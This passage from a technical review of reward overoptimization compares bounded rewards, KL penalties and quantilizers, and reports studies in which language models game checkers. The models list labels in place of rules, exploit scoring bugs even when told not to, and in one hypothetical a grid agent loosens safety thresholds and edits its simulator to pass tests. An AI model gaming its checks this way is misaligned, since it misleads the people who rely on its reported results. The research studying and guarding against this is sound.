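A fixed bound can also fail. Fu and colleagues tried a steeper sigmoid, shifted three points to the right. Its output always lies between 0 and 1 and preserves the order of the answers, but learning was slow at first and reward hacking followed. At a lead of 1.4 points, where the reward model's predictions start to be unreliable, this function has reached less than 1% of its maximum, so nearly all the reward is for scores that can't be trusted much. The shape of a bounded reward therefore matters, and choosing where it should level off requires some knowledge of where the reward model goes wrong.

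### Other models and training algorithms

Fu and colleagues repeated the comparison between PAR and unshaped scores on a second dataset with four base models. Under PPO, the unshaped run on the larger Gemma2-9B first showed ordinary overoptimization, with the proxy reward rising while answers got worse. Then the proxy reward collapsed and the win rate fell to zero. The unshaped run on Llama3.1-8B was similar. PAR remained stable on both models. On Qwen3-4B-Base, neither reward led to a collapse, and PAR made little difference.

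Overoptimization does not explain the collapse that followed it, because a policy that was successfully exploiting its reward would keep the proxy high. When both rewards fall, training itself has probably broken down, and Fu and colleagues attribute this to the critic. Results with Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C), another algorithm that uses a critic, partly support this explanation. With unshaped scores, the win rate fell to 40% on Gemma2-2B and to zero on Gemma2-9B, while PAR prevented both collapses. However, Llama3.1-8B was stable under A2C with either reward.

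PAR made less difference under GRPO, which has no critic. On Llama3.1-8B, the win rate with unshaped scores fell from about 68% to 52%, while PAR's declined in the same way but less, ending near 62%. On Qwen3-4B-Base, unshaped scores did slightly better, with 84% to PAR's 81%. Fu and colleagues take the smaller effect as support for their explanation. But GRPO also standardizes rewards, which cancels much of any change in scale. That alone could have shrunk PAR's advantage, even if the lack of a critic had no effect.

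They also acknowledge that PAR does little for peak performance, the win rate of the best version saved during training. Its main benefit is that the model stays good for longer, which gives an engineer more time to stop training. The reward also levels off during this period, which helps the engineer decide when to stop.

The size explanation is seriously limited, because removing extreme scores barely lifts the chatbot above its old peak. If those scores were the only obstacle, it should improve much more. This suggests that the chatbot can learn little more from the reward model, whatever the scale of the scores. On Llama3.1-8B, Direct Preference Optimization, which learns directly from the human comparisons and has no reward to bound, reached about 74%, well above either GRPO run.

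### When the reward is already 0 or 1

Pass/fail tests offer a cleaner way to check the size explanation, because their scores can't become extreme. Squashing these scores is equivalent to changing β, since any increasing function of a reward with only two values rescales it. If extreme scores were the only cause of overoptimization, models trained on pass/fail tests should not game them.

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) trained a small language model to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker tested only the end of the answer, and each prompt contained a hint that made it easy to get the end right and the rest wrong. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the model's answers passed the checker on 99.4% of test prompts but were correct on 2.2%.

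Moya and colleagues also proved that the training record can't reveal such errors. It holds the prompts, answers and pass marks, and would look the same if every accepted answer were right. Transforming the reward adds no information to that record, so it can't separate the two cases. Information about correctness did help. When the researchers audited a quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct training, the model reached 95.2% correctness. Auditing all of them raised this only to 97.2%.

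The flaw in that laboratory case was planted, but language models also find flaws on their own. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) asked models to find the rule that separates eastbound trains from westbound ones, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". A simple checker tests only whether the proposed rule labels the given trains correctly. Some models gave no rule and just listed each train's label. To detect this, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and checked whether the answer still worked, as a real rule would.

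The GPT-5 family and Olmo 3, which had been trained with automatically checked rewards, took this shortcut, while models without that training, including GPT-4o, never did. GPT-5-mini took it 0, 32 and 84 times at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Because comparisons between model families can mislead, the researchers also trained two copies of one base model that differed only in the checker. With the simple checker, a gap between apparent and real success opened midway through training and kept widening, but it stayed near zero with the checker that renamed the trains. Both rewards had the same bound, so the difference came from which answers each checker accepted.

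Flawed checkers are common in practice. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 examples from one coding model's training data. In 19.4% of them, the code passed its tests but behaved differently from the proper fix on a case described in the task.

Developers and evaluators also report high rates of gaming in finished models. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited bugs in scoring code, even though they could say, when asked, that users wouldn't want this. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reproduces METR's rates for one set of prompts, where the model hacked in 80% of runs both with the original prompt and with one that asked it not to cheat. In early 2026, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 attempted to hack about 80% of the time on an early version of a coding benchmark.

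*Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports hacking rates of 37.5% for that model and 45.0% for Opus 4.6 on coding problems that are impossible to solve honestly. Instructing the models not to hack lowered the rates to 20.0% and 37.5%, respectively.

These figures show that models often game pass/fail tests, but they are weaker evidence of the cause, because they come from evaluations after training and companies rarely publish the rewards they used in training. The controlled experiments are better evidence that training on a bounded reward can cause this gaming.

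### When flawed tests do little harm

Training on flawed tests does not always produce a noticeably worse model. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 programming tasks, using either the original tests (about three per task) or a larger set (about 105 per task). Zhang fixed the main comparisons in advance and used no KL penalty. The original tests rewarded wrong programs and inflated the reward by 8.4 percentage points. On inspection, nearly half of the suspicious passes were real bugs. Yet on new tasks, the model trained with the larger set scored only 0.2 points higher, and the analysis ruled out a gap of more than about 0.75 points.

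The share of rewarded programs that were wrong was at its long-run level from the first training steps. The untrained model already made the same mistakes. Zhang concludes that training selected existing errors instead of teaching the model to exploit the tests, but limits this conclusion to small models and 400 training steps.

The result matches the theory of pass/fail rewards. Correct programs and buggy programs that pass get the same reward, so the ideal policy keeps them in their original proportions. Neither explanation of overoptimization predicts a shift toward the buggy programs, because their scores are no larger and they rank no higher. Moya and colleagues' model is harder to explain. Its initial training examples included equal shares of correct answers and wrong answers that were accepted, so the ideal policy would have stayed close to an even split, but almost every accepted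 answer ended up wrong.

*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) offers a reason real training can break a tie. They trained a tiny network on 64 single-digit multiplication problems with a checker that accepted the right answer and one chosen wrong answer to each problem. Sometimes the accepted wrong answer was different for every problem, and sometimes it was the same for all 64. The checker's error rate was the same in both cases.

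At the start, about 13% of rewarded answers were wrong. Training lowered this to 2.5% when each wrong answer passed on only one problem. When one wrong answer passed on every problem, the average rose to 16%, but runs varied so much that this rise could be chance. At a learning rate three times higher, the share of wrong answers rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points.

Errors can spread between problems because one network answers all of them. Rewarding a wrong answer on one problem makes the network more likely to give it on others, and rejecting it makes the network less likely to. When Li and colleagues gave every problem its own parameters, the effect disappeared. They suggest that this is why earlier studies disagree about whether training amplifies errors. It would also explain why scattered bugs in Zhang's tests did little harm, while Moya and colleagues' model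 came to rely on a shortcut that works on every prompt. Two repairs to the multiplication checker that removed equally many errors led to final accuracies up to 38 points apart, so neither the size of the reward nor the number of errors determined the damage.

### Rubric scores between 0 and 1

Tests with a single correct answer don't suit medical advice or essays. For these, developers often write a weighted list of criteria for each prompt, called a rubric, and have a language model check each criterion. The reward is the share of the total weight that belongs to criteria the answer meets, so it always lies between 0 and 1.

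Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong checker. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria for which the policy had just started to earn credit and counted those that all three frontier models on a reference panel rejected.

| Checker | Medical questions | Science questions |
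|---|---|---|
| Weak | from 39% to 65% | from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak checker, the reward kept rising long after the panel's scores had leveled off. On a separate health benchmark, the model peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong checker, it was still improving at the end. The scale and rubrics were the same in both cases, so the difference came from which answers earned credit.

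A better checker could not fix flaws in the rubrics themselves. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), the rubric-based checker scored the trained model's answers higher on 85.8% of prompts, but judges who didn't see the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including some statement. The trained model's answers became more complete, but also much less concise and less accurate. This is a failure of order, because the rubric ranked the worse answer higher on most prompts.

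Some bounded rewards resist gaming longer than others. *Echo-N1* (2025), a study of empathetic dialogue, compared two rewards, the predicted probability of beating a reference answer and a coarser version that keeps only discrete levels. The discrete reward performed better and delayed reward hacking. Both rewards are bounded, so the bound can't explain the difference. The discrete reward creates ties, which removes the incentive to move from a good answer to one with a slightly higher predicted probability.

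### A comparison at equal KL divergence

None of these experiments compares bounded and unbounded rewards at the same KL divergence, which would separate the effect of a reward's shape from the effect of the optimization pressure it causes. The closest work is a theoretical result in *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which instead holds the range and distribution of the scores fixed and changes only their order.

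They assume that both the true reward and the proxy are spread evenly between 0 and 1 over the starting model's answers. The KL divergence of the ideal policy then depends only on β, no matter how badly the proxy ranks the answers. The table applies their formula to a proxy that ranks the worse half of the answers correctly and the better half in reverse. The win rate is the chance of beating a random answer from the starting model.

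| β | KL divergence | Win rate, correct order | Win rate, top half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 66% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 81% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 90% | 60% |
| 0.02 | 2.91 | 98% | 52% |

The last column shows overoptimization without extreme scores. The win rate rises, peaks and falls back toward 50%, while the proxy reward keeps increasing. Errors among bad answers matter much less than errors among the best ones. Zhang and colleagues found that a proxy that ranks only the top 10% of answers correctly quickly approaches the best possible result as the KL divergence grows.

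Their training experiments support the same conclusion. They improved rubrics by having a language model compare pairs of excellent answers and add criteria that distinguished them. On health questions, this raised the trained model's win rate against a stronger model from 21.7% to 34.4%. The rewards always stayed between 0 and 1.

### Which failures each explanation covers

The size of scores explains the failures in which training breaks down, and those in which rare, enormous scores raise the average reward with almost no KL divergence. It probably also explains much of the difference between 0.1% and 70.8% in Fu and colleagues' comparison, although lower optimization pressure could account for a large part of that. The order of scores explains the rubric results, the limited gain in peak performance, and any failure of best-of-n sampling, which uses only ranks. It is also the better explanation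 when light-tailed reward models lead to overoptimization, which Kwa and colleagues attribute to dependent errors. Gaming of pass/fail tests is also a problem of order, although in this case the test gives good and bad answers the same score and the training process determines which the model learns to produce.

The two explanations also interact. A wrong order determines which answers the policy ends up favoring, and the size of the scores affects how many good answers it gives before then. In the earlier three-answer example, at a KL divergence of 1.1, raw scores give 16% good answers and 16% exploits, while sigmoid scores give about 72% good answers and 0.2% exploits. Squashing can therefore do more than reduce optimization pressure, at least in theory.

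An experiment could test whether this happens with real reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes a suitable setup from Gao and colleagues' work. A large "gold" reward model stands in for human judgment, and a smaller proxy is trained on the gold model's preference labels. Researchers would freeze one proxy and derive from it several rewards that rank responses identically: the raw score, the raw score divided by a constant, the centered sigmoid, and the sigmoid shifted to the right. They would then use the same algorithm to train a chatbot on each reward at many values of β, and plot the gold score against the KL divergence.

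The raw score divided by a constant is the control. In theory, its curve should match the raw score's, because rescaling changes only which β reaches a given divergence. A gap between these two curves would indicate a problem in training, such as an unstable critic. If the sigmoid's curve also matched the raw score's, squashing would have worked only by lowering the pressure. If the sigmoid's curve were higher, the relative size of the scores would matter apart from the pressure. If every curve eventually turned down, the cause would be an error in the ranking that none of the functions could remove. A second set of runs could then keep the sigmoid and correct the proxy's ranking of its highest-scoring answers, to see whether the downturn disappeared.

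The algorithm should not standardize rewards within each group, as GRPO does, since that would obscure the differences under study. Researchers could also run the experiment without training, and with less compute, by drawing 10,000 answers per prompt from the starting model and reweighting them by exp(reward/β). This gives the ideal policy for that pool and rules out any effect of the critic. But reweighting the pool can't produce a KL divergence above log 10,000, about 9.2, so this method would miss exploits that appear only under stronger optimization.

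## Whether limits on the optimizer do what a bound on the reward cannot

If a reward model ranks some bad answers above good ones, squashing its scores leaves that ranking unchanged. A designer can instead limit the optimizer so that it rarely produces the bad answers, even though they score highest. Designers usually do this by penalizing KL divergence, capping it, or stopping training early.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes the most ambitious argument for limiting the optimizer. It proves, under strong assumptions, that an agent able to fully maximize a fixed proxy reward will do catastrophically badly on average unless the proxy contains a prohibitive amount of information about the true reward. The true reward in the model always lies between −1 and 1, so the result doesn't depend on the true reward being unbounded.

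### Harmless incompetence and harmful competence

In the model, a designer writes down a proxy reward for outcomes. The agent then learns how the world works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Marklund and colleagues judge the result against two baselines.

The "contemporary value" is the best true reward that a policy can get with no information about the world or the designer's wishes. For example, a robot controlled by a random neural network falls over, which is useless but does no damage. The "primordial value" is what a highly capable agent achieves when it maximizes a reward unrelated to the true one. A superintelligent robot that maximized the output of a random network might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. The researchers are concerned with cases where the primordial value is close to 0 and the contemporary value is well above it. They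 call performance catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the two.

Bounding the true reward doesn't prevent a fall from 0.95 to 0, because both values are within the bounds. Bounding the proxy doesn't help either, because the theorem also covers bounded proxies and squashing a proxy adds no information about what the designer wants.

### How much information a safe proxy needs

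A simplified case shows where the information requirement comes from. Suppose every outcome is either safe, with a true reward of 1, or unsafe, with a true reward of 0. Only one conceivable outcome in a million is safe, but a random policy produces a safe one 95% of the time, because an incompetent agent mostly leaves the world as it is. Each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, and the designer doesn't know which ones are.

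Marklund and colleagues sort the outcomes at random into groups, here a million of them, and let exactly one group be attainable. The agent picks the highest-scoring outcome in that group. For the agent to be safe 90% of the time, the proxy's favorite outcome must be safe in about 90% of the groups, since any of them could turn out to be the attainable one. An uninformed proxy would succeed in one group in a million. The information needed to do better is at least

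(1 / chance that an outcome is attainable) · KL(90% ‖ one in a million)

The KL divergence here is about 17.5 bits, so the proxy needs at least 17.5 million bits in total. One comparison between two answers gives at most one bit.

Their practical example is a coding agent that runs software for an electricity grid. Its proxy counts outages and simulation tests passed, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger shutdowns and then alters the simulator to keep passing. Designers could patch this flaw once they saw it, but there are too many possible flaws to list in advance. Each outcome is a whole history of requests, data and logs that might take terabytes to specify, and a safe proxy might need to cover millions or billions of such outcomes.

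The terabyte figure is right only if safe histories are extraordinarily rare. The theorem counts the bits needed to pick out a safe history, not to describe it in full. If one history in a million is safe, picking one out takes about 20 bits, however long the history is.

### When outcomes resemble one another

The proof assumes that true rewards are independent across outcomes, so learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about any other. In practice, someone who dislikes a blackout on Tuesday will also dislike one on Wednesday, and reward models are useful only because true rewards are related in this way.

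Marklund and colleagues give a partial answer. They group outcomes into cells so that all outcomes in a cell have the same true reward, and rewards in different cells are independent. The requirement then depends on the chance that a capable agent can reach a cell. They argue that this chance may be no higher than the chance that it can reach a single outcome, because an agent that can reach one outcome can usually reach similar ones.

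Suppose a cell contains a million outcomes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. If either all of them are attainable or none are, the proxy needs 17.5 million bits. If each is attainable independently, the agent can reach at least one of them 63% of the time, and the requirement drops to 28 bits. The theorem uses the most attainable cell, so a single broad category that a capable agent could nearly always reach would make the requirement trivial.

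The theorem treats all outcomes in a cell as equally good. "The grid runs as it did last year" looks like such a cell, but a capable agent might find a terrible outcome that fits the description. The theorem therefore shows how hard the designer's job would be if preferences generalized poorly, but it does not show how well they generalize.

### Why a little pressure beats none

In the same paper, Marklund and colleagues prove a more encouraging result for weak optimizers, which they call Goldilocks' law. They start from a random mixture of the best uninformed policies and penalize KL divergence from it. For any amount of information above zero, some proxy containing no more than that amount beats the contemporary value at some level of optimization pressure. The result requires only that some of the starting policies can be truly better than others.

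The exponential tilt shows why. When 1/β is close to zero, raising it changes the average true reward at a rate equal to the covariance between the proxy and the true reward under the reference policy. If the two are even weakly positively correlated there, optimizing the proxy improves the policy at first. When 1/β is large, the average true reward depends mostly on how good the outputs with the highest proxy scores actually are.

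The law guarantees only that a suitable proxy and pressure exist. The gain could be tiny, and the designer still has to find out when to stop optimizing.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed the quantilizer, an agent with a fixed limit on its optimization. It sorts the actions in a reference distribution by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). The reference distribution might be the actions a person would be likely to take.

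The safety guarantee takes two lines to derive. The top fraction has a total probability of q, so choosing from it multiplies the probability of each action there by 1/q and reduces all others to zero. (An action on the boundary may be only partly included.) No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. If c(a) is a hidden cost of action a, and is never negative, then

Σ π_q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ π_ref(a) · c(a)

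Suppose one in a million of a human trader's plans would crash the market, at a cost of $1 billion to everyone else. The expected hidden cost of a plan is then $1,000. A quantilizer that chooses from the top 10% of plans has an expected hidden cost of at most $10,000, and one that chooses from the top 1% has at most $100,000. If a plan that crashes the market makes the most money, a maximizer chooses it and the cost is the full $1 billion.

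*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The choice is fairly safe even if nobody inspects each apple. Taylor also proved that no other method achieves a higher proxy reward under the same limit on how much more likely any action can become.

Exponential tilting has a similar guarantee when the reward lies between 0 and B, with exp(B/β) in place of 1/q. The table compares the two methods on the earlier three-answer example, where 10% of the original answers are good and 0.01% are exploits. The tilt uses sigmoid scores.

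| Largest multiplier allowed | Good answers, quantilizer | Exploits, quantilizer | Good answers, tilt | Exploits, tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 21% | 0.03% |
| 100 | 99% | 1% | 39% | 0.07% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 10% | 61% | 0.14% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 100% | 79% | 0.24% |

With a limit of 10, the quantilizer is far more useful, because it gives every answer in the top fraction the full multiplier. This also makes it more dangerous at higher limits, where exploits make up a growing share of that fraction. Squashing the scores would not change the quantilizer's columns, since it uses only the order of the answers.

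Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee. The hidden harm from the winning draft can't exceed the total from all n drafts, so its expected harm is at most n times that of a single draft.

### What the reference policy must be like

A multiplier of 10 is reassuring only if the reference policy rarely does anything terrible. If 10% of its answers are exploits and they score highest, a quantilizer with q at 0.1 produces only exploits. The reference policy must also produce good answers often enough for a small multiplier to make them common. *Embedded Agency* asks where such a trusted distribution would come from, which neither guarantee establishes.

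A simple satisficer might build a maximizer to reach its target. A quantilizer with a human reference distribution would seldom do this, because it imitates people and they seldom do it.

Long tasks weaken the protection. Suppose a disaster requires ten particular actions in a row, each of which a person would take 10% of the time. A person would complete the sequence once in ten billion attempts, but a quantilizer that chooses each action separately, with q at 0.1, could complete it every time. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to sequences of decisions, but it assumes that costs are independent, which a disaster built from individually harmless steps would seem to violate.

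Ryan Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) examines which kinds of hidden error quantilizing suits. If the proxy omits only losses, and these could be enormous, quantilizing gives the best guaranteed result. If instead no hidden loss exceeds some amount c, but hidden benefits can be of any size, benefits elsewhere could mask losses among the top actions. A quantilizer, like a maximizer, might then lose c every time, so the designer may as well either maximize or imitate the reference policy.

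Unlike a bound on the proxy, a bound on *true losses* can therefore justify optimizing harder, but only if the worst loss is tolerable. Carey thought such a bound was unrealistic for AI systems whose actions could do astronomical harm, and in Marklund and colleagues' model the true loss is bounded but still catastrophic.

The GreaterWrong forum's reference entry *Quantilization* describes quantilizers as more a theoretical tool than a practical design. Limits on KL divergence have a much longer experimental record.

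### Measuring the peak

Gao and colleagues made the standard measurements of overoptimization in 2022. Their gold reward model, the stand-in for human judgment, had 6 billion parameters and labeled 100,000 comparisons. They trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimized a chatbot against each proxy, and tracked the gold score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

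best-of-n: d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Both formulas rise to a peak and then fall. If they continued to hold, best-of-n would lose its entire gain at four times the KL divergence of its peak, and reinforcement learning would lose its gain at about seven times the KL divergence of its own peak.

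Larger proxies gave better results, and more data generally did too, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Making the chatbot larger hardly changed the KL divergence at which the gold score peaked.

Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. It made training settle earlier, so Gao and colleagues compared its effect to early stopping, though they warned that the result might depend on the training settings. If the result holds generally, how far the policy moves matters more than whether a penalty or early stopping limits it.

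The same pattern appears in methods that train a chatbot directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts as a stand-in for the true reward and found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted the results well, with half the error of a quadratic fit. Designers using these methods have no reward score to bound, but they can still limit the divergence.

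### Setting the budget by the amount of data

Gao and colleagues could not find an equally clean rule for how the amount of data affects the peak. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026. Their model has a large set of possible responses whose true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A fraction p of the responses is relevant to any given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, they proved that

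gain in true reward ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The budget limits the gain because, when rewards follow a bell curve, a policy that moves only K from the reference policy can't raise the average reward by more than σ√(2K). The data limit it because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and give no information about the others, whose expected reward is therefore only average. The best of the roughly 2pM relevant responses in the data is about σ√(2·log(2pM)) above average.

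Designers can rank a pool of about √(2M) responses by comparing every pair. For large budgets and datasets, the resulting gain is within a factor of √2 of this ceiling.

The practical advice is to let the budget K grow like log(pM). A smaller budget leaves information unused, while a larger one risks overoptimization. Doubling the data adds only about 0.7 to the recommended budget, which in best-of-n sampling means roughly doubling the number of drafts.

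This advice covers how the budget should grow, but not its exact size. With 300,000 comparisons and p equal to 1, the ceiling allows useful optimization up to a KL divergence of about 13.3, while the pool construction supports only about 6.7. For best-of-n, these limits correspond to about 1.6 million and 2,000 drafts. In practice, p is also unknown.

To test the predicted effect of data, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They collected 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, formed 300 pairs per prompt, and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and looked for how many responses the proxy should choose from for its choices to get the highest gold score.

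This peak rose in line with √(log M). For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), 500 times as much data would raise it by only about 40%.

The pattern also held for exponential tilting, for the larger proxies, and when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. The evidence for the square root in particular is weaker. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted almost as well as the square root with exact labels and slightly better with noisy ones. For the two larger proxies with exact labels, the square root fitted significantly better than log M did.

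The gold scores of individual prompts did not follow a bell curve exactly, which suggests that the law can hold even when scores depart somewhat from the theory. But the experiments located each peak by looking at the gold score, which a designer can't do, so they give more direct evidence of the peak's height than of whether setting K from M would find it. They also reweighted or selected existing responses and used no human judges, so tests with trained policies and real preferences are still needed.

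The theoretical ceiling applies to every method of using the comparisons, including training on a squashed reward. Within this model, squashing the reward may help a policy reach the ceiling but can't raise it.

### What a limit costs

A KL budget restricts good discoveries as much as bad ones. Turning a one-in-a-million answer into half of a chatbot's output requires a KL divergence of about 6.2 nats, whether the answer is a good proof or an exploit. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that making agents optimize less strongly when they act probably wouldn't be a cost-effective safety measure. It argues that such a limit would weaken all planning and execution, and describes shortening the planning horizon as a way to avoid long-range optimization without losing short-range performance.

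One reply is that the lost gains may not be real. Under Aouad and colleagues' law, raising the budget beyond log(pM) adds no true reward, so capping it there loses none. This reply is convincing for a reward model trained on limited comparisons, but less so for a reliable test, such as a proof checker, where a rare high-scoring answer is usually worth finding.

Designers can also add information during training. Marklund and colleagues' theorem applies to a proxy fixed in advance, and they suggest continually updating the proxy from the designer's feedback. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of training a new reward model in each of k rounds. If their constants stayed the same and each round covered an equal share of the distance d, the final gain would rise by b·d·log k. Envelope sampling serves a similar purpose by having experts check answers that optimization would make common.

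A KL budget limits an average, so it can leave rare answers almost unrestrained. With a budget of 1, an exploit that starts at one in a million can grow to 9.5% of the output. Heavy-tailed errors make this worse, because a policy can then gain very large proxy reward while using little of the budget. A quantilizer that chooses from the top 37% of answers also has a KL divergence of 1, but it can raise the same exploit only to 2.7 in a million. Limiting how much likelier each answer can become is therefore much stricter than limiting the KL divergence.

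### KL penalties in recent training

Standard RLHF still uses a KL penalty to limit how much the policy exploits errors in the reward model, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

Training on automatically checked answers often omits the KL penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on a large open model, found that the best strength for the penalty varies by subject and that mathematics can benefit from a weak penalty or none. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, drops it. *Beyond Where to Look* (2026) reports better results with DAPO than with GRPO, but DAPO also makes several other changes, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of removing the penalty.

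Memory limits are another reason to drop the penalty. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which trained a model for science and mathematics problems, removed it because the reference model would not fit in the memory of its two-processor setup. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) used no penalty or reference model in its small-scale experiments. *Frontier Learning* (2026) set the penalty weight to 0, except in its longest runs, where it used 0.0001.

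Some developers have found that training without the penalty can give worse results. *ReToolSQL* (2026) trained a model to write database queries. Without a penalty, the variety of its outputs collapsed within 40 steps and its accuracy soon leveled off. Starting the penalty's weight, β, at 0.005, lowering it to 0.001 at step 40 and removing the penalty at step 80 kept accuracy rising for longer. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without a KL penalty got worse during training when rewards were sparse. The penalty in that study applied to moving away from a recent version of the policy, so it slowed each change without limiting how far the policy could move in total.

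*A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO* (2026) reports that most methods for training on checked answers clip each update to limit its size. Adding a constraint based on KL divergence improved stability and results in mathematics. Clipping alone lets a policy drift far. If each update can make a word 20% more likely, a hundred updates could make a rare word about 80 million times as likely.

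These developers mostly keep the penalty to stabilize training or preserve variety, not to prevent reward hacking, and they set its weight accordingly. A β of 0.005 is far too small to protect against exploits, even with rewards between 0 and 1. Dropping the penalty would be reasonable if the checkers were nearly perfect, but models have learned to game simple ones. The largest companies seldom disclose their settings, which may differ from those in published research.

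### Using a bound and a limit together

Together, a bounded reward and a KL penalty ensure that training multiplies the probability of any answer by at most exp(B/β), where B is the bound on the reward and β is the weight of the penalty. With only the bound, the policy can still move entirely to the highest-scoring answers, and with only the penalty, training can multiply the probability of an answer with a huge score by almost any factor.

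*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) applies this to image generation with a reward of 1 for a correct image and 0 otherwise. At the optimum, training multiplies the odds of a correct image by e^(1/β). If β is 0.2, a model that succeeds 1% of the time would succeed 60% of the time, while no single image could become more than 148 times as likely. A fairly strict limit can therefore still allow a useful improvement, provided the model already succeeds occasionally.

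In the three-answer example, neither bounding the reward nor raising β is enough alone, since exploits take over with raw scores at a β of 0.1 and with sigmoid scores at a β of 0.01. Combining them effectively therefore requires a larger β than many current recipes use. Fu and colleagues' experiments on sigmoid rewards don't test the combination properly, because their β was only 0.005. The sigmoid did lengthen the period in which an engineer could stop training safely, which makes early stopping easier.

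Soft best-of-n sampling, which weights each draft by exp(r/β), combines the two limits in a different way. If rewards lie between 0 and B, the other n − 1 drafts each have a weight of at least 1, so no answer can become more than

n · exp(B/β) / (exp(B/β) + n − 1)

times as likely as before. With 100 drafts, B at 1 and β at 0.2, the largest multiplier is 60. Ordinary best-of-100 allows 100, and exponential tilting with the same β allows 148. In Aminian and colleagues' experiments, this softer selection reduced overoptimization, especially when the proxy was poor. A multiplier of 60 would keep a one-in-a-million exploit rare, but it offers no guarantee against flattery that already appears in 2% of answers.
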